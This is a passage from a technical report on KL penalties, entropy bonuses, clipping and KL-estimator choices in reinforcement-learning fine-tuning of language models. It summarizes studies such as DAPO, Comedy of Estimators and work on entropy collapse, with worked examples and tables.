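| Exact updates | Fixed reference: A, B, C | Previous policy: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2%, 32.1%, 8.7% | 59.2%, 32.1%, 8.7% |
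| 10 | unchanged | 81.9%, 18.1%, 0.001% |
| 100 | unchanged | 99.997%, 0.003%, about 0% |

The previous-policy penalty slows the collapse onto A but doesn't prevent it. By the formula, stopping after k exact updates gives the same policy as a fixed penalty of weight η/k, which suggests why early stopping could replace the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

PPO's clipping approximates a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. It acts on w, the ratio of a sampled token's new probability to its old one. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) shows that limiting a common estimate of the KL divergence is equivalent to keeping w within a band. If the estimate is w − 1 − log w and the limit is 0.02, the band runs from 0.81 to 1.21, close to PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2.

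The band moves with the policy, so a token whose probability rises by 20% in every batch never leaves it. After 100 batches, that token is 80 million times as likely as at the start, and a KL penalty towards the fixed reference would subtract 18β from the reward whenever the policy produced it.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a training recipe that uses a KL penalty to limit the policy's total drift from the reference model. The recipe also compares the current policy with the older policy that generated the samples. If the two differ too much on a response with a negative advantage, the recipe drops that response from the loss to keep the model from learning from outdated samples.

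A compromise is to replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) credits this technique with keeping the benefits of the KL penalty in long runs without holding back performance. By the formula above, if the policy reached its target before each replacement, m rounds with weight β would lead to the same target as a single round with weight β/m.

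### How the previous-policy penalty averages out errors

Slowing changes to the policy has a statistical benefit, which *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) analyzes for value iteration. This method repeatedly estimates each action's q-value, which is how much reward will follow it, and updates the policy to favor actions with high estimates. Without regularization, the policy always picks the action with the highest latest estimate, so a random error in one estimate can change its choice completely.

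With a previous-policy KL penalty, each update adds the new estimate to everything that earlier updates contributed. Starting from equal probabilities, the policy after k rounds satisfies

log π_k(a) = (q₁(a) + q₂(a) + … + q_k(a)) / η + constant

The sum is k times the average of all past estimates, so the policy prefers the action with the best average. Independent errors partly cancel in that average. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0.9, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The latest pair of estimates ranks the actions wrongly 44% of the time, but the averages over 100 rounds do so only 8% of the time.

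Vieillard and colleagues use this to bound how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. Their bound depends on the average error, whereas earlier bounds added up the sizes of individual errors. It also grows linearly rather than quadratically with the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards matter.

The drawback is slower learning. Early estimates describe the rewards that follow under a poor policy, and a plain average never discards them. An entropy bonus of weight λ solves this problem. Each update then raises the old probabilities to the power f = η/(η + λ) before adding the new estimate, which gives

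log π_k(a) = (q_k(a) + f·q_{k−1}(a) + f²·q_{k−2}(a) + …) / (η + λ) + constant

Vieillard and colleagues write the factor as λ/(λ + τ), where λ is the KL weight and τ is the entropy weight. In this report, λ remains the entropy weight.

With η = 0.09 and λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.9. The latest estimate then makes up 10% of the average, one from ten rounds earlier 3.5%, and one from fifty rounds earlier 0.05%. The next table compares this fading average with the alternatives. The first two rows are for independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the last row is for the case where the first ten estimates were each too low by 1.

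| Remaining error | Latest estimate only | Plain average | Fading average, f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error after 50 rounds | 1 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Random error after 1,000 rounds | 1 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Effect of ten bad early estimates after 50 rounds | 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Only the previous-policy penalty reduces random error, and only the entropy bonus removes outdated estimates. But the penalty doesn't affect where training ends. If the q-values stop changing, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to e^(q/λ), which don't depend on η. The penalty would therefore seem redundant in an ablation that compared only the final optima, even though it makes learning much less erratic.

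An ordinary KL penalty towards a fixed reference also makes old estimates fade. With all three terms, the factor becomes η/(η + β + λ), and the policy settles at the joint target derived earlier for the KL penalty and entropy bonus. So a run that already has PPO's clipping and a KL penalty doesn't need an entropy bonus to make old estimates fade.

Vieillard and colleagues also trained neural networks with a wide range of KL and entropy weights. According to the published reviews of *Leverage the Average*, the KL penalty helped, and the entropy bonus worked better with it than without it, but the KL penalty alone might be enough. How strongly the policy should favor the highest estimates depended on the problem. One reviewer thought the number of test environments was small, and another noted that the theory shows no benefit from entropy alone.

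### How many samples the combination needs

*KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Kozuno, Yang and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how many samples value iteration needs when it uses an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the previous policy. In a problem with n combinations of situation and action and a horizon of h steps, any algorithm needs at least about n·h³/ε² samples to guarantee a policy within ε of the best. The regularized method matches this limit up to constant and logarithmic factors when ε is small enough. Q-learning, a standard method, needs h times as many samples just to estimate the values to the same accuracy.

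In Kozuno and colleagues' analysis, the KL penalty makes the algorithm robust to sampling error, and the entropy bonus reduces the number of rounds it needs. With a horizon of 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs on the order of 100,000 rounds with the KL penalty alone, but about 100 can be enough with both terms. Fewer rounds leave more samples for each round.

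Kozuno and colleagues state, without printing the proof, that the KL penalty alone also reaches the optimal sample count, but only for ε up to 1/h². With the entropy bonus added, the guarantee holds for ε up to 1/h for the final policy, or up to 1/√h if the algorithm keeps all its past policies and follows them in sequence. For a horizon h of 100, these limits are 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1.

In their analysis, both weights shrink towards zero while the ratio between them stays fixed. The two terms therefore leave the best policy unchanged, and their whole benefit comes from changing the path that training takes.

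A penalty towards a fixed reference can also reduce the number of samples needed, for a different reason. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves that learning the regularized policy takes about n·h³/(ε · max(ε, β)) samples over a wide range of ε. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is a tenth of the number needed without regularization. The saving applies only if the developer wants the regularized policy. Approximating the unregularized optimum requires a β so small that the saving disappears, which Liu notes is consistent with the result of Kozuno and colleagues.

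These theorems don't apply directly to language models. They assume a separate table entry for every situation and action, but there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A neural network shares its parameters across texts, so an update for one changes the probabilities of others. The theory of Vieillard and colleagues also assumes exact policy updates, whereas fine-tuning takes a few gradient steps. The theorems rely on averaging value estimates, which GRPO doesn't keep.

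The sources of error differ too. In the analysis by Kozuno and colleagues, errors come from random changes in the environment. When a language model writes a token, the next state is always the old text plus that token, so the randomness comes from which answers the policy samples. Averaging over updates can reduce this noise, but it can't correct the errors of a learned reward model that gives the same answer the same wrong score every time.

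### Entropy and the shape of the objective

Gradient ascent can get stuck at a suboptimal policy even when the gradients are exact. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) showed this with an agent in a five-by-five grid that had the best reward in one corner and a smaller reward in another. About 25% of random starting policies ended at the smaller reward. Adding an entropy bonus and gradually reducing it during training lowered that share to zero.

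A policy that almost always goes to the smaller reward lies in a flat region of the objective, where the gradient is close to zero, and worse policies lie between it and the best one. With the entropy bonus, the objective increases in many directions from the same point.

A choice between two answers shows where the flatness comes from. If the better answer has probability p and gets Δ more reward than the other, the gradient on the policy's preference for it is p(1 − p)Δ. With p = 0.001 and Δ = 0.1, this is about 0.0001. An entropy bonus of weight 0.05 makes this gradient about 4.5 times as large. A KL penalty of the same weight has the same effect if the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. If the reference model also gives the better answer a probability of 0.001, the KL penalty adds nothing to the gradient. The entropy bonus can therefore help a policy move away from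 a poor preference that it inherited from the reference model.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained simulated robots, adjusting the randomness of the policy directly instead of adding a bonus. For two of the robots, Hopper and Walker, the best learning rate was ten times larger for the most random policies than for the least random ones. With more randomness, the curvature of the objective varied less during training, so larger steps were safe. More random policies also reached final rewards two to eight times as high, even though they were tested with the randomness turned off. For a third robot, HalfCheetah, final rewards were similar at all levels of randomness. These policies had only hundreds of parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

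In these experiments, the randomness was absent at the end. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show what can happen if the entropy bonus stays at full strength. In their simplest example, the agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one, and then picks a number from −1 to 1. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The entropy of an even choice from a continuous range is the logarithm of the range's width, so it is negative for a narrow range. With an entropy weight of 1 and no discounting, the two states are worth:

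| State | Reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, choosing from a range of width 0.2 | 1 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Bad, choosing from a range of width 2 | −1 | 0.69 | −0.31 |

The bad state has the higher total because the agent can act at random there. When Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximizes reward plus entropy, it learned to prefer the bad state, while PPO learned to prefer the good one. With a simulated quadrotor, soft actor-critic learned to follow a path under simplified physics but always failed under realistic physics, while PPO succeeded from the same starting point. Zhang and colleagues stress that the problem is in the optimum itself, so longer training would not fix it.

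A KL penalty can avoid this trap if the reference model is already competent. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 1 and replaces the entropy bonus. If the reference model picks a rewarded number with probability p, the good state is worth about 1 + log p and the bad state −1, so the good state is worth more when p exceeds 13.5%. If the reference model picks numbers evenly, p is only 10% and the trained model still falls into the trap. Language models face similar situations in code and mathematics, where one wrong symbol can ruin a solution. A pretrained model usually writes the right symbol much more often than chance, and a KL penalty, unlike an entropy bonus, uses that knowledge.

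### KL estimators and their gradients

Programs have to estimate the KL penalty from sampled text, and some common ways of doing so don't produce the penalty that the developer intended. For a sampled output, the usual estimates are

k₁ = log(π/π_ref)

k₂ = ½ (log(π/π_ref))²

k₃ = π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

In the earlier example, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. k₁ and k₃ average to the correct KL divergence, 0.085, while k₂ averages 0.080. The standard deviation of a single sample is 0.39 for k₁ but 0.08 for k₃. This accuracy is the usual argument for k₃, which GRPO uses. But the optimizer follows the gradient of the penalty, which can be wrong even when the estimate of the KL divergence is accurate.

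The gradient also depends on whether the estimate goes into the reward or the loss. A program can subtract it from the reward and treat it as a constant, which raises or lowers the sampled output's reward. It can also add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it directly, but differentiating it on each sample leaves out part of the gradient, because changing the policy also changes which outputs it samples.

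*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared k₁ and k₃ in both places while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The table lists its results next to the push that each version gives in the three-output example, relative to the average sample. A correct penalty should make A less likely and B and C more likely.

| Version | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C | Training |
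|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | −0.25 | +0.49 | +0.78 | stable |
| k₃ in the loss | −0.29 | +0.50 | +1.00 | stable |
| k₁ in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| k₃ in the reward | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.22 | collapsed |

Only k₁ in the reward gives the correct gradient. With k₃ in the reward, the penalty pushes in the wrong direction. Because k₃ is never negative, it lowers the reward for C even though C is already too rare, and the penalty grows as C becomes rarer. Shah and colleagues saw partial or complete collapse at every weight they tried, from 0.05 to 1.

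With k₁ in the loss, the average gradient is zero whatever the reference model. The term adds only noise, much like adding the same constant to every reward without subtracting it. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way with a weight of 0.5 and could hardly distinguish the run from one with no KL penalty. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, the noise made Llama's training unstable at three of the four weights.

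Liu and colleagues prove that putting k₂ in the loss gives the same average gradient as putting k₁ in the reward, as long as the samples come from the current policy. The proof treats the whole response as a single choice. Applying k₂ to each token separately leaves out the effect of early tokens on the divergence of later ones, so the gradients no longer match exactly.

### Why k₃ in the loss is stable but uneven

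GRPO puts the k₃ estimate of the KL penalty in the loss, which multiplies each sample's gradient by 1 − π_ref/π. The correct factor is log(π/π_ref). The two nearly agree when the policy is close to the reference model. If the policy makes a token 1,000 times as likely as the reference model does, the correct factor is 6.9 but GRPO's is only 0.999. If the policy makes a token one-thousandth as likely, the correct factor is −6.9 but GRPO's is −999. Liu and colleagues therefore describe GRPO's penalty as too weak when the policy makes a token much more likely than the reference model does, and explosive when it makes a token much less likely.

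Shah and colleagues view k₃ more favorably. When k₃ is in the loss, its average gradient is that of a forward KL divergence at each token, which is a sensible penalty even if it isn't the intended one. This view and the less favorable one can both be right. Suppose the policy gives one of two words a probability of 99.9% and the reference model gives each 50%. Nearly all of the penalty's average gradient then comes from the word that the policy samples once in a thousand times, with a factor of −499. A batch that samples this choice 256 times has only a 23% chance of including that word, so the penalty has almost no effect in most batches and a large effect in the rest.

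The problem gets worse when k₃ is computed over whole responses, because log ratios add up over tokens. If a response is e²⁰ times as likely under the reference model as under the policy, k₃ is about 485 million, while k₂ is 200. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested the three estimators on Sudoku with a diffusion model, which fills in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Training with k₂ was stable and reached the highest reward.

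Reusing old samples introduces another error. PPO and GRPO often take several steps on a batch, so the policy being trained soon differs from the one that generated the text. Developers can correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its new to its old probability. When the KL estimate is part of the reward, this correction covers it too, but Liu and colleagues report that programs usually omit it when the estimate is in the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies k₃ by this ratio. Differentiating the ratio along with k₃ also restores the missing part of the gradient.

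### Does the choice of estimator affect results?

Shah and colleagues found that k₁ in the reward gave better models than k₃ in the loss. With β = 0.05, the average relative improvements were:

| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty. The same weight β doesn't constrain the model equally in both versions, and both did best at the smallest weight tested. An even smaller weight might have helped GRPO's version more than the other. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no KL penalty did best.

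Another experiment gives better evidence that the gradient matters. Putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, even for k₃. Shah and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with β = 0.1. Models trained with k₁ in both places, k₃ in both places or k₁ in the reward alone all outperformed the one with k₃ in the loss alone. The model with k₃ in both places did best on the science questions, so k₃ itself does not explain the weaker results from using it in the loss alone.

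The effect on randomness is less clear. Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with k₂ than with k₃ when both were in the loss. Shah and colleagues found lower entropy with k₁ in the reward than with k₃ in the loss, although k₁ in the reward and k₂ in the loss should behave similarly. The two studies used different models and penalty weights, and Shah and colleagues say that the entropy they measured doesn't explain the difference in performance.

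The KL penalty was more clearly useful when training relied on old samples. Large training runs often generate text and update the model in parallel, so the samples come from a policy several updates behind. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game at three levels of delay. A KL weight of only 0.005 stabilized otherwise unstable training, whether the penalty used k₁ in the reward or k₃ in the loss. The penalty towards the fixed reference therefore had some of the stabilizing effect one would expect from a penalty towards the previous policy.

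### When a second term makes up for a faulty first one

These implementation errors could also explain why stacking regularizers can help. A developer who puts k₁ in the loss with β = 0.1 has no KL penalty, despite appearing to have one. If the developer then adds an entropy bonus and the results improve, the ablation has compared one working regularizer with none, although it seems to show that entropy adds something to KL.

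With k₃ in the loss, the KL penalty works, but unevenly. An entropy bonus can use the whole next-token distribution, including words the policy didn't sample. In the example with the 99.9% word, such a bonus pushes towards the rarer word in every batch, while the KL penalty mostly does so only when the policy samples that word. The bonus could therefore stabilize training even if a correctly implemented KL penalty would have made it unnecessary.

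Neither study of estimators tests this, because Liu and colleagues turned the entropy bonus off and Shah and colleagues didn't vary it. A researcher could test it by moving the KL penalty into the reward as k₁, retuning its weight, and repeating the ablation. If the gain from the entropy bonus disappears, the bonus was compensating for the estimator.

This explanation is less likely for the red-teaming results of Hong and colleagues, because they used PPO, whose implementations usually subtract k₁ from the reward, and because most of their gain came from novelty rewards. The explanation is more plausible for models trained with GRPO, where k₃ in the loss is common. Shah and colleagues list the settings that select k₁ in the reward in three popular training libraries. The setting names and defaults differ between libraries, so two papers that both report "KL penalty, β = 0.1" may have trained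 with different penalties.

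## Training on checkable answers: when a term can be dropped

Developers who train models on mathematics and programming problems often leave out the KL penalty, which avoids the difficulties of estimating it. In RLHF, the penalty is used mainly to stop the policy from exploiting a learned reward model, but here a program checks each answer, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. The penalty can still preserve diversity and stabilize training, so dropping it isn't always safe.

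### Why a correct reward weakens the case for a KL penalty

A program that compares a final answer with the known one is as reliable on strange solutions as on familiar ones, unlike a learned reward model. Suppose the policy gives a correct solution a probability of 1%, while the reference model gives it only 10⁻²². A KL penalty with β = 0.05 then subtracts 0.05 · log(10²⁰), or 2.3 points, from the solution's reward of 1. The argument for dropping the penalty is weaker for code, where a faulty program may pass an incomplete set of tests.

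*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty on similar grounds. A model can move far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length, so DAPO's developers see no need to restrict that movement. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on problems rewritten to have whole-number answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows how accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose as they added each technique to the ones above it.

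| Technique added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight in the loss | 42% |
| Train only on prompts with both right and wrong answers | 50% |

The final model beat the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model, and it took half as many training steps. But no row in the table tests the KL penalty, so the result shows that a good recipe can work without the penalty but doesn't show that removing it helped.

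Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also has no KL penalty, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO's objective in all three of its reinforcement-learning stages. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

ProRL, a 2025 recipe from NVIDIA for runs of more than 2,000 steps, keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model. It combines the penalty with DAPO's higher clipping limit. ProRL's developers argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mostly to base models. ProRL starts from a model that has already learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning, and such a model has more worth preserving.

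### How entropy collapses

Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the policy usually becomes very certain very quickly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, using eleven models from four families and three training algorithms, all with a KL weight of zero. In the first twelfth of training, Cui and colleagues found, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. The score R on held-out problems closely followed

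R = −a · e^H + b

where H is the policy's entropy and a and b are constants fitted to each model. A fit to the first 36 steps predicted the scores of the next 200 to within about one percentage point.

With invented values of a = 10 and b = 50, the score is 22.8 at an entropy of 1, 38.9 at 0.1, and 40 at zero. A run whose entropy has fallen from 1 to 0.1 can therefore gain only 1.1 more points. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy improves by using up entropy and stops improving when the entropy runs out.

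They trace the fall to a covariance. For one choice of token, a small step of plain policy gradient changes the entropy by about

ΔH ≈ −s · Cov[log π(a), π(a) · A(a)]

where s is the step size and A(a) is the advantage of token a. *Entropy Control in LLM-RL*, a survey, gives the same formula. Entropy falls when the policy already favors the tokens with high advantages:

| Token's probability | Advantage | Effect on entropy |
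|---|---|---|
| High | Positive | Falls |
| Low | Negative | Falls |
| Low | Positive | Rises |
| High | Negative | Rises |

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and only one leads to the right answer. If the more likely token is right, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, the covariance is 0.036, and entropy falls. If the less likely token is right, the covariance is −0.036 and entropy rises just as fast. The first case is more common because a fairly competent model is usually right when it is confident. In the experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

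The fitted curve doesn't prove that low entropy causes the plateau. A model that has learned everything it can from its training problems would also have low entropy and stop improving.

### Restraining a few tokens instead of all of them

A small share of tokens contributes most of the covariance, so Cui and colleagues restrain only those. Clip-Cov removes a few high-covariance tokens from the update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives typical settings for KL-Cov as a penalty weight of 1 on the top 0.02% of tokens, or 200 tokens in a batch of a million. The penalty measures the distance from the policy that generated the batch, not from the fixed reference model, so it slows the policy's change at these tokens but doesn't keep it close to its starting point.

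verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page by the same researchers in the documentation of a training library, compares the methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. These are the average scores:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The page describes the gains as covering every benchmark, but in its figures Clip-Cov scores slightly below GRPO on the AMC competition for both models. When GRPO's entropy had leveled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high, and KL-Cov also scored better. On GRPO's fitted curve, higher entropy always means a lower score, so the KL-Cov run can't lie on it. The curve therefore describes runs without entropy control and doesn't limit what a different objective can achieve.

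Later comparisons are less favorable to Clip-Cov. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 42.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with Clip-Cov and 42.5% with GRPO. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods at two model sizes. Clip-Cov had the best average for the 3-billion-parameter model, and KL-Cov had the best for the 7-billion-parameter model. But when the 7-billion-parameter model was trained with Clip-Cov, its MATH500 score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its outputs ran to the length limit, and it almost stopped giving final answers in the required format. When all the answers in a group are wrong, the advantages are zero, so a model that fails almost every time gets little training signal to help it recover.

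The same study found that ranking the methods by accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by entropy. With GTPO, entropy fell close to zero early in training, but the model still solved 71.0% of MATH500 at the first attempt. Entropy during training is therefore a poor guide to whether a run needs another regularizer.

### Asymmetric clipping

PPO and GRPO already affect entropy by clipping probability ratios. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to above 1.2% in one batch. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, so clipping doesn't restrain its rise. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28. If a useful token rises to the limit in every batch, it takes 16 batches to go from 1% to 50%, compared with 22 under the usual limit.

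The lower limit has the opposite effect. It mostly protects rare tokens, because a small change to the model can easily cut their probability by a fifth. *DAPO* leaves it at 0.8, since lowering it would let training push the probability of rare tokens towards zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the two effects by analyzing random rewards, which favor no answer over another. It proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. In mathematics training with real rewards, adjusting the limits was enough to prevent entropy collapse.

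Asymmetric clipping can therefore partly replace an entropy bonus without adding a term to the objective. It has no effect when the developer makes only one update per batch, because the ratio is then exactly 1. However, Li, Zhou and colleagues report in *The Choice of Divergence* that DAPO's limit of 1.28 crashed their mathematics training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they returned to 1.2 for that model.

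### Plain entropy bonuses

The ordinary entropy bonus has a mixed record in this setting. Cui and colleagues found both it and a KL penalty towards the reference model ineffective. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes runs with the same configuration, including an entropy weight of 0.001, on two sets of mathematics problems. Entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other. The covariance formula suggests that this happened because the bonus that raises entropy has a fixed weight, while the strength of the opposing effect depends on how often the model's confident choices are right, which varies with the problems.

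Skywork's developers responded by adjusting the weight during training. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) compares a fixed weight with an adaptive one. With the fixed weight, entropy rose sharply midway through training and the responses grew longer with repeated reasoning, but mathematics scores didn't improve. The adaptive weight prevented this instability and gave similar accuracy with shorter answers, which saved computation.

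*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a practical objection to an exact entropy bonus, which needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a response of 16,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 2.4 billion numbers. The paper proposes an estimate that avoids storing them, together with an adaptive weight. It describes clipping as helpful but suggests that stable training may still require explicit control of entropy.

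*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports better performance on complex problems after adding an entropy-based term to the advantage. Unlike the usual entropy bonus, this term changes how strongly training reinforces particular tokens. Dai and colleagues found that a bonus for surprising answers helped when it shrank during training but did nothing when it was constant.

These studies show that a KL penalty, an entropy bonus and a raised clipping limit can each affect entropy. None of them trains models with every combination of the three, so they don't show whether a well-tuned clipping limit would make the entropy bonus redundant.

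### Diversity without a KL penalty in a path-finding problem

A correct reward doesn't determine how varied the model's correct answers will be. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a one-layer transformer that learns to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. They first trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on ten random paths for each training pair of start and goal. They then trained it with plain policy gradient, giving a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise.

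Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its diversity fell until it gave only one path for each pair. The researchers measured diversity by drawing 100 samples per pair and counting the different correct paths. Accuracy on new pairs also began to fall as training continued.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss continues even after the model has stopped making mistakes. Suppose two next steps are equally good and each has a probability of 50%. The model samples one and earns the reward, and training raises that step's probability to, say, 55%. Sampling the other step would have made the split equally uneven. A later sample may reverse the change, but on average the distribution moves further from an even split. Both steps earn the same reward, so the drift comes entirely from sampling.

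GRPO would avoid this drift, because when every answer in a group is correct, they all have zero advantage and produce no update. The model can still lose variety on problems where some of its answers are wrong.

With a KL penalty, the path-finding model kept many correct paths but no longer reached full training accuracy. Heavier penalties preserved more paths and lowered accuracy further. The theory gives the usual KL target for each step, except that a step whose probability has reached zero can stay at zero.

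The loss of accuracy from the penalty depends on its weight and on the reference model. If the reference model gives the only valid next step a probability of 1%, the target gives it 6.9% at a weight of 0.5 and 99.6% at a weight of 0.1. A developer may therefore be able to keep the diversity with little loss of accuracy when the starting model is competent, but a weak model must be allowed to change more.

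Q-learning, which trains the model to predict future reward, also preserved diversity without any penalty by driving the scores of all valid next steps to the same value. It worked only when the model received feedback on individual steps. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the model was rewarded only for the complete path.

### When the model rewards its own confidence

Reasoning training is much riskier without a correct reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs, with rewards computed from the models' own confidence instead of test cases. One reward is the negative of the average token entropy, which is an entropy bonus with the sign reversed. The others are higher when the token distribution is further from uniform (self-certainty), when the sampled tokens have high probability (trajectory entropy),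 or when there is a wide gap in probability between the two most likely tokens (probability disparity).

In the main experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and no KL penalty, training with each of the four rewards gave early gains and then collapsed. By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. Some later runs failed by filling the entire length limit instead. GRPO with rewards from real test cases also had no KL penalty, but its responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens and its accuracy reached 15.4%.

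Jin and colleagues then added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 to the confidence rewards. The table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of each run.

| Reward | No KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Token entropy | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Probability disparity | 13.3% | 14.1% |

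The penalty slowed the loss of entropy but did not prevent collapse. For the last three rewards, it replaced overlong outputs with short ones. The large improvement in the first row is partly an artifact, because the penalized run stopped at step 80 while the other ran to step 200.

A light penalty can't make a bad reward safe, because under the KL target formula, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers at this weight multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

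Switching to a correct reward later did not fully repair the damage. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps of GRPO brought accuracy to 15.1%, close to the result of using GRPO from the start. After 105 steps, the same amount of GRPO brought it to only 12.0%. But not every model collapsed as badly. Qwen3-4B reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench with self-certainty and 34.6% with GRPO.

### Forward KL on problems the model can already solve

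Even with a correct reward, training on one task can make a model worse at others. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues use a forward KL penalty to prevent this. They first have the starting model answer each training problem eight times. Problems it nearly always solves go into a retention set, and the rest into an exploration set. The policy trains on the exploration set for reward alone, with no KL penalty. On the retention set, it trains only to keep giving high probability to the starting model's correct answers.

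Like InstructGPT's pretraining term, this penalty amounts to ordinary training on saved text, so the method rehearses what the model has already learned. It also doesn't require keeping a reference model in memory during training. A second version uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries on the Bird dataset, then tested it on Bird, on a second SQL dataset called Spider, and on mathematics. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six benchmarks, with k from 8 to 64.

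| Model | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, every method greatly improved the model's first answer but made it less likely to succeed within sixteen attempts than before training. Reverse KL recovered about as much of that drop as forward KL. The two penalties differed clearly outside the training data, where forward KL preserved the model's mathematical ability and reverse KL did worse than no penalty.

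This is good evidence that rehearsing solved problems helps, but weaker evidence that the direction of the divergence matters. The reverse penalty was applied to hard problems and the forward penalty to nearly solved ones, so the two runs differ in their problems as well as their formula. A fairer test would also apply reverse KL to the retention set.

The amount of rehearsal also mattered. When the researchers put every problem in both sets, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, above the starting model, but accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4. When they kept only problems with eight correct answers out of eight in the retention set, it shrank to 692 of 8,958 problems, but the model trained this way still beat GRPO and DAPO on every reported SQL measure.

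In another experiment, the researchers tested diversity directly by building a model that writes SQL solutions in five styles, training it further, and counting the styles among 32 answers to each question. After training with reverse KL, most answers used the same style. Forward KL preserved much more variety.

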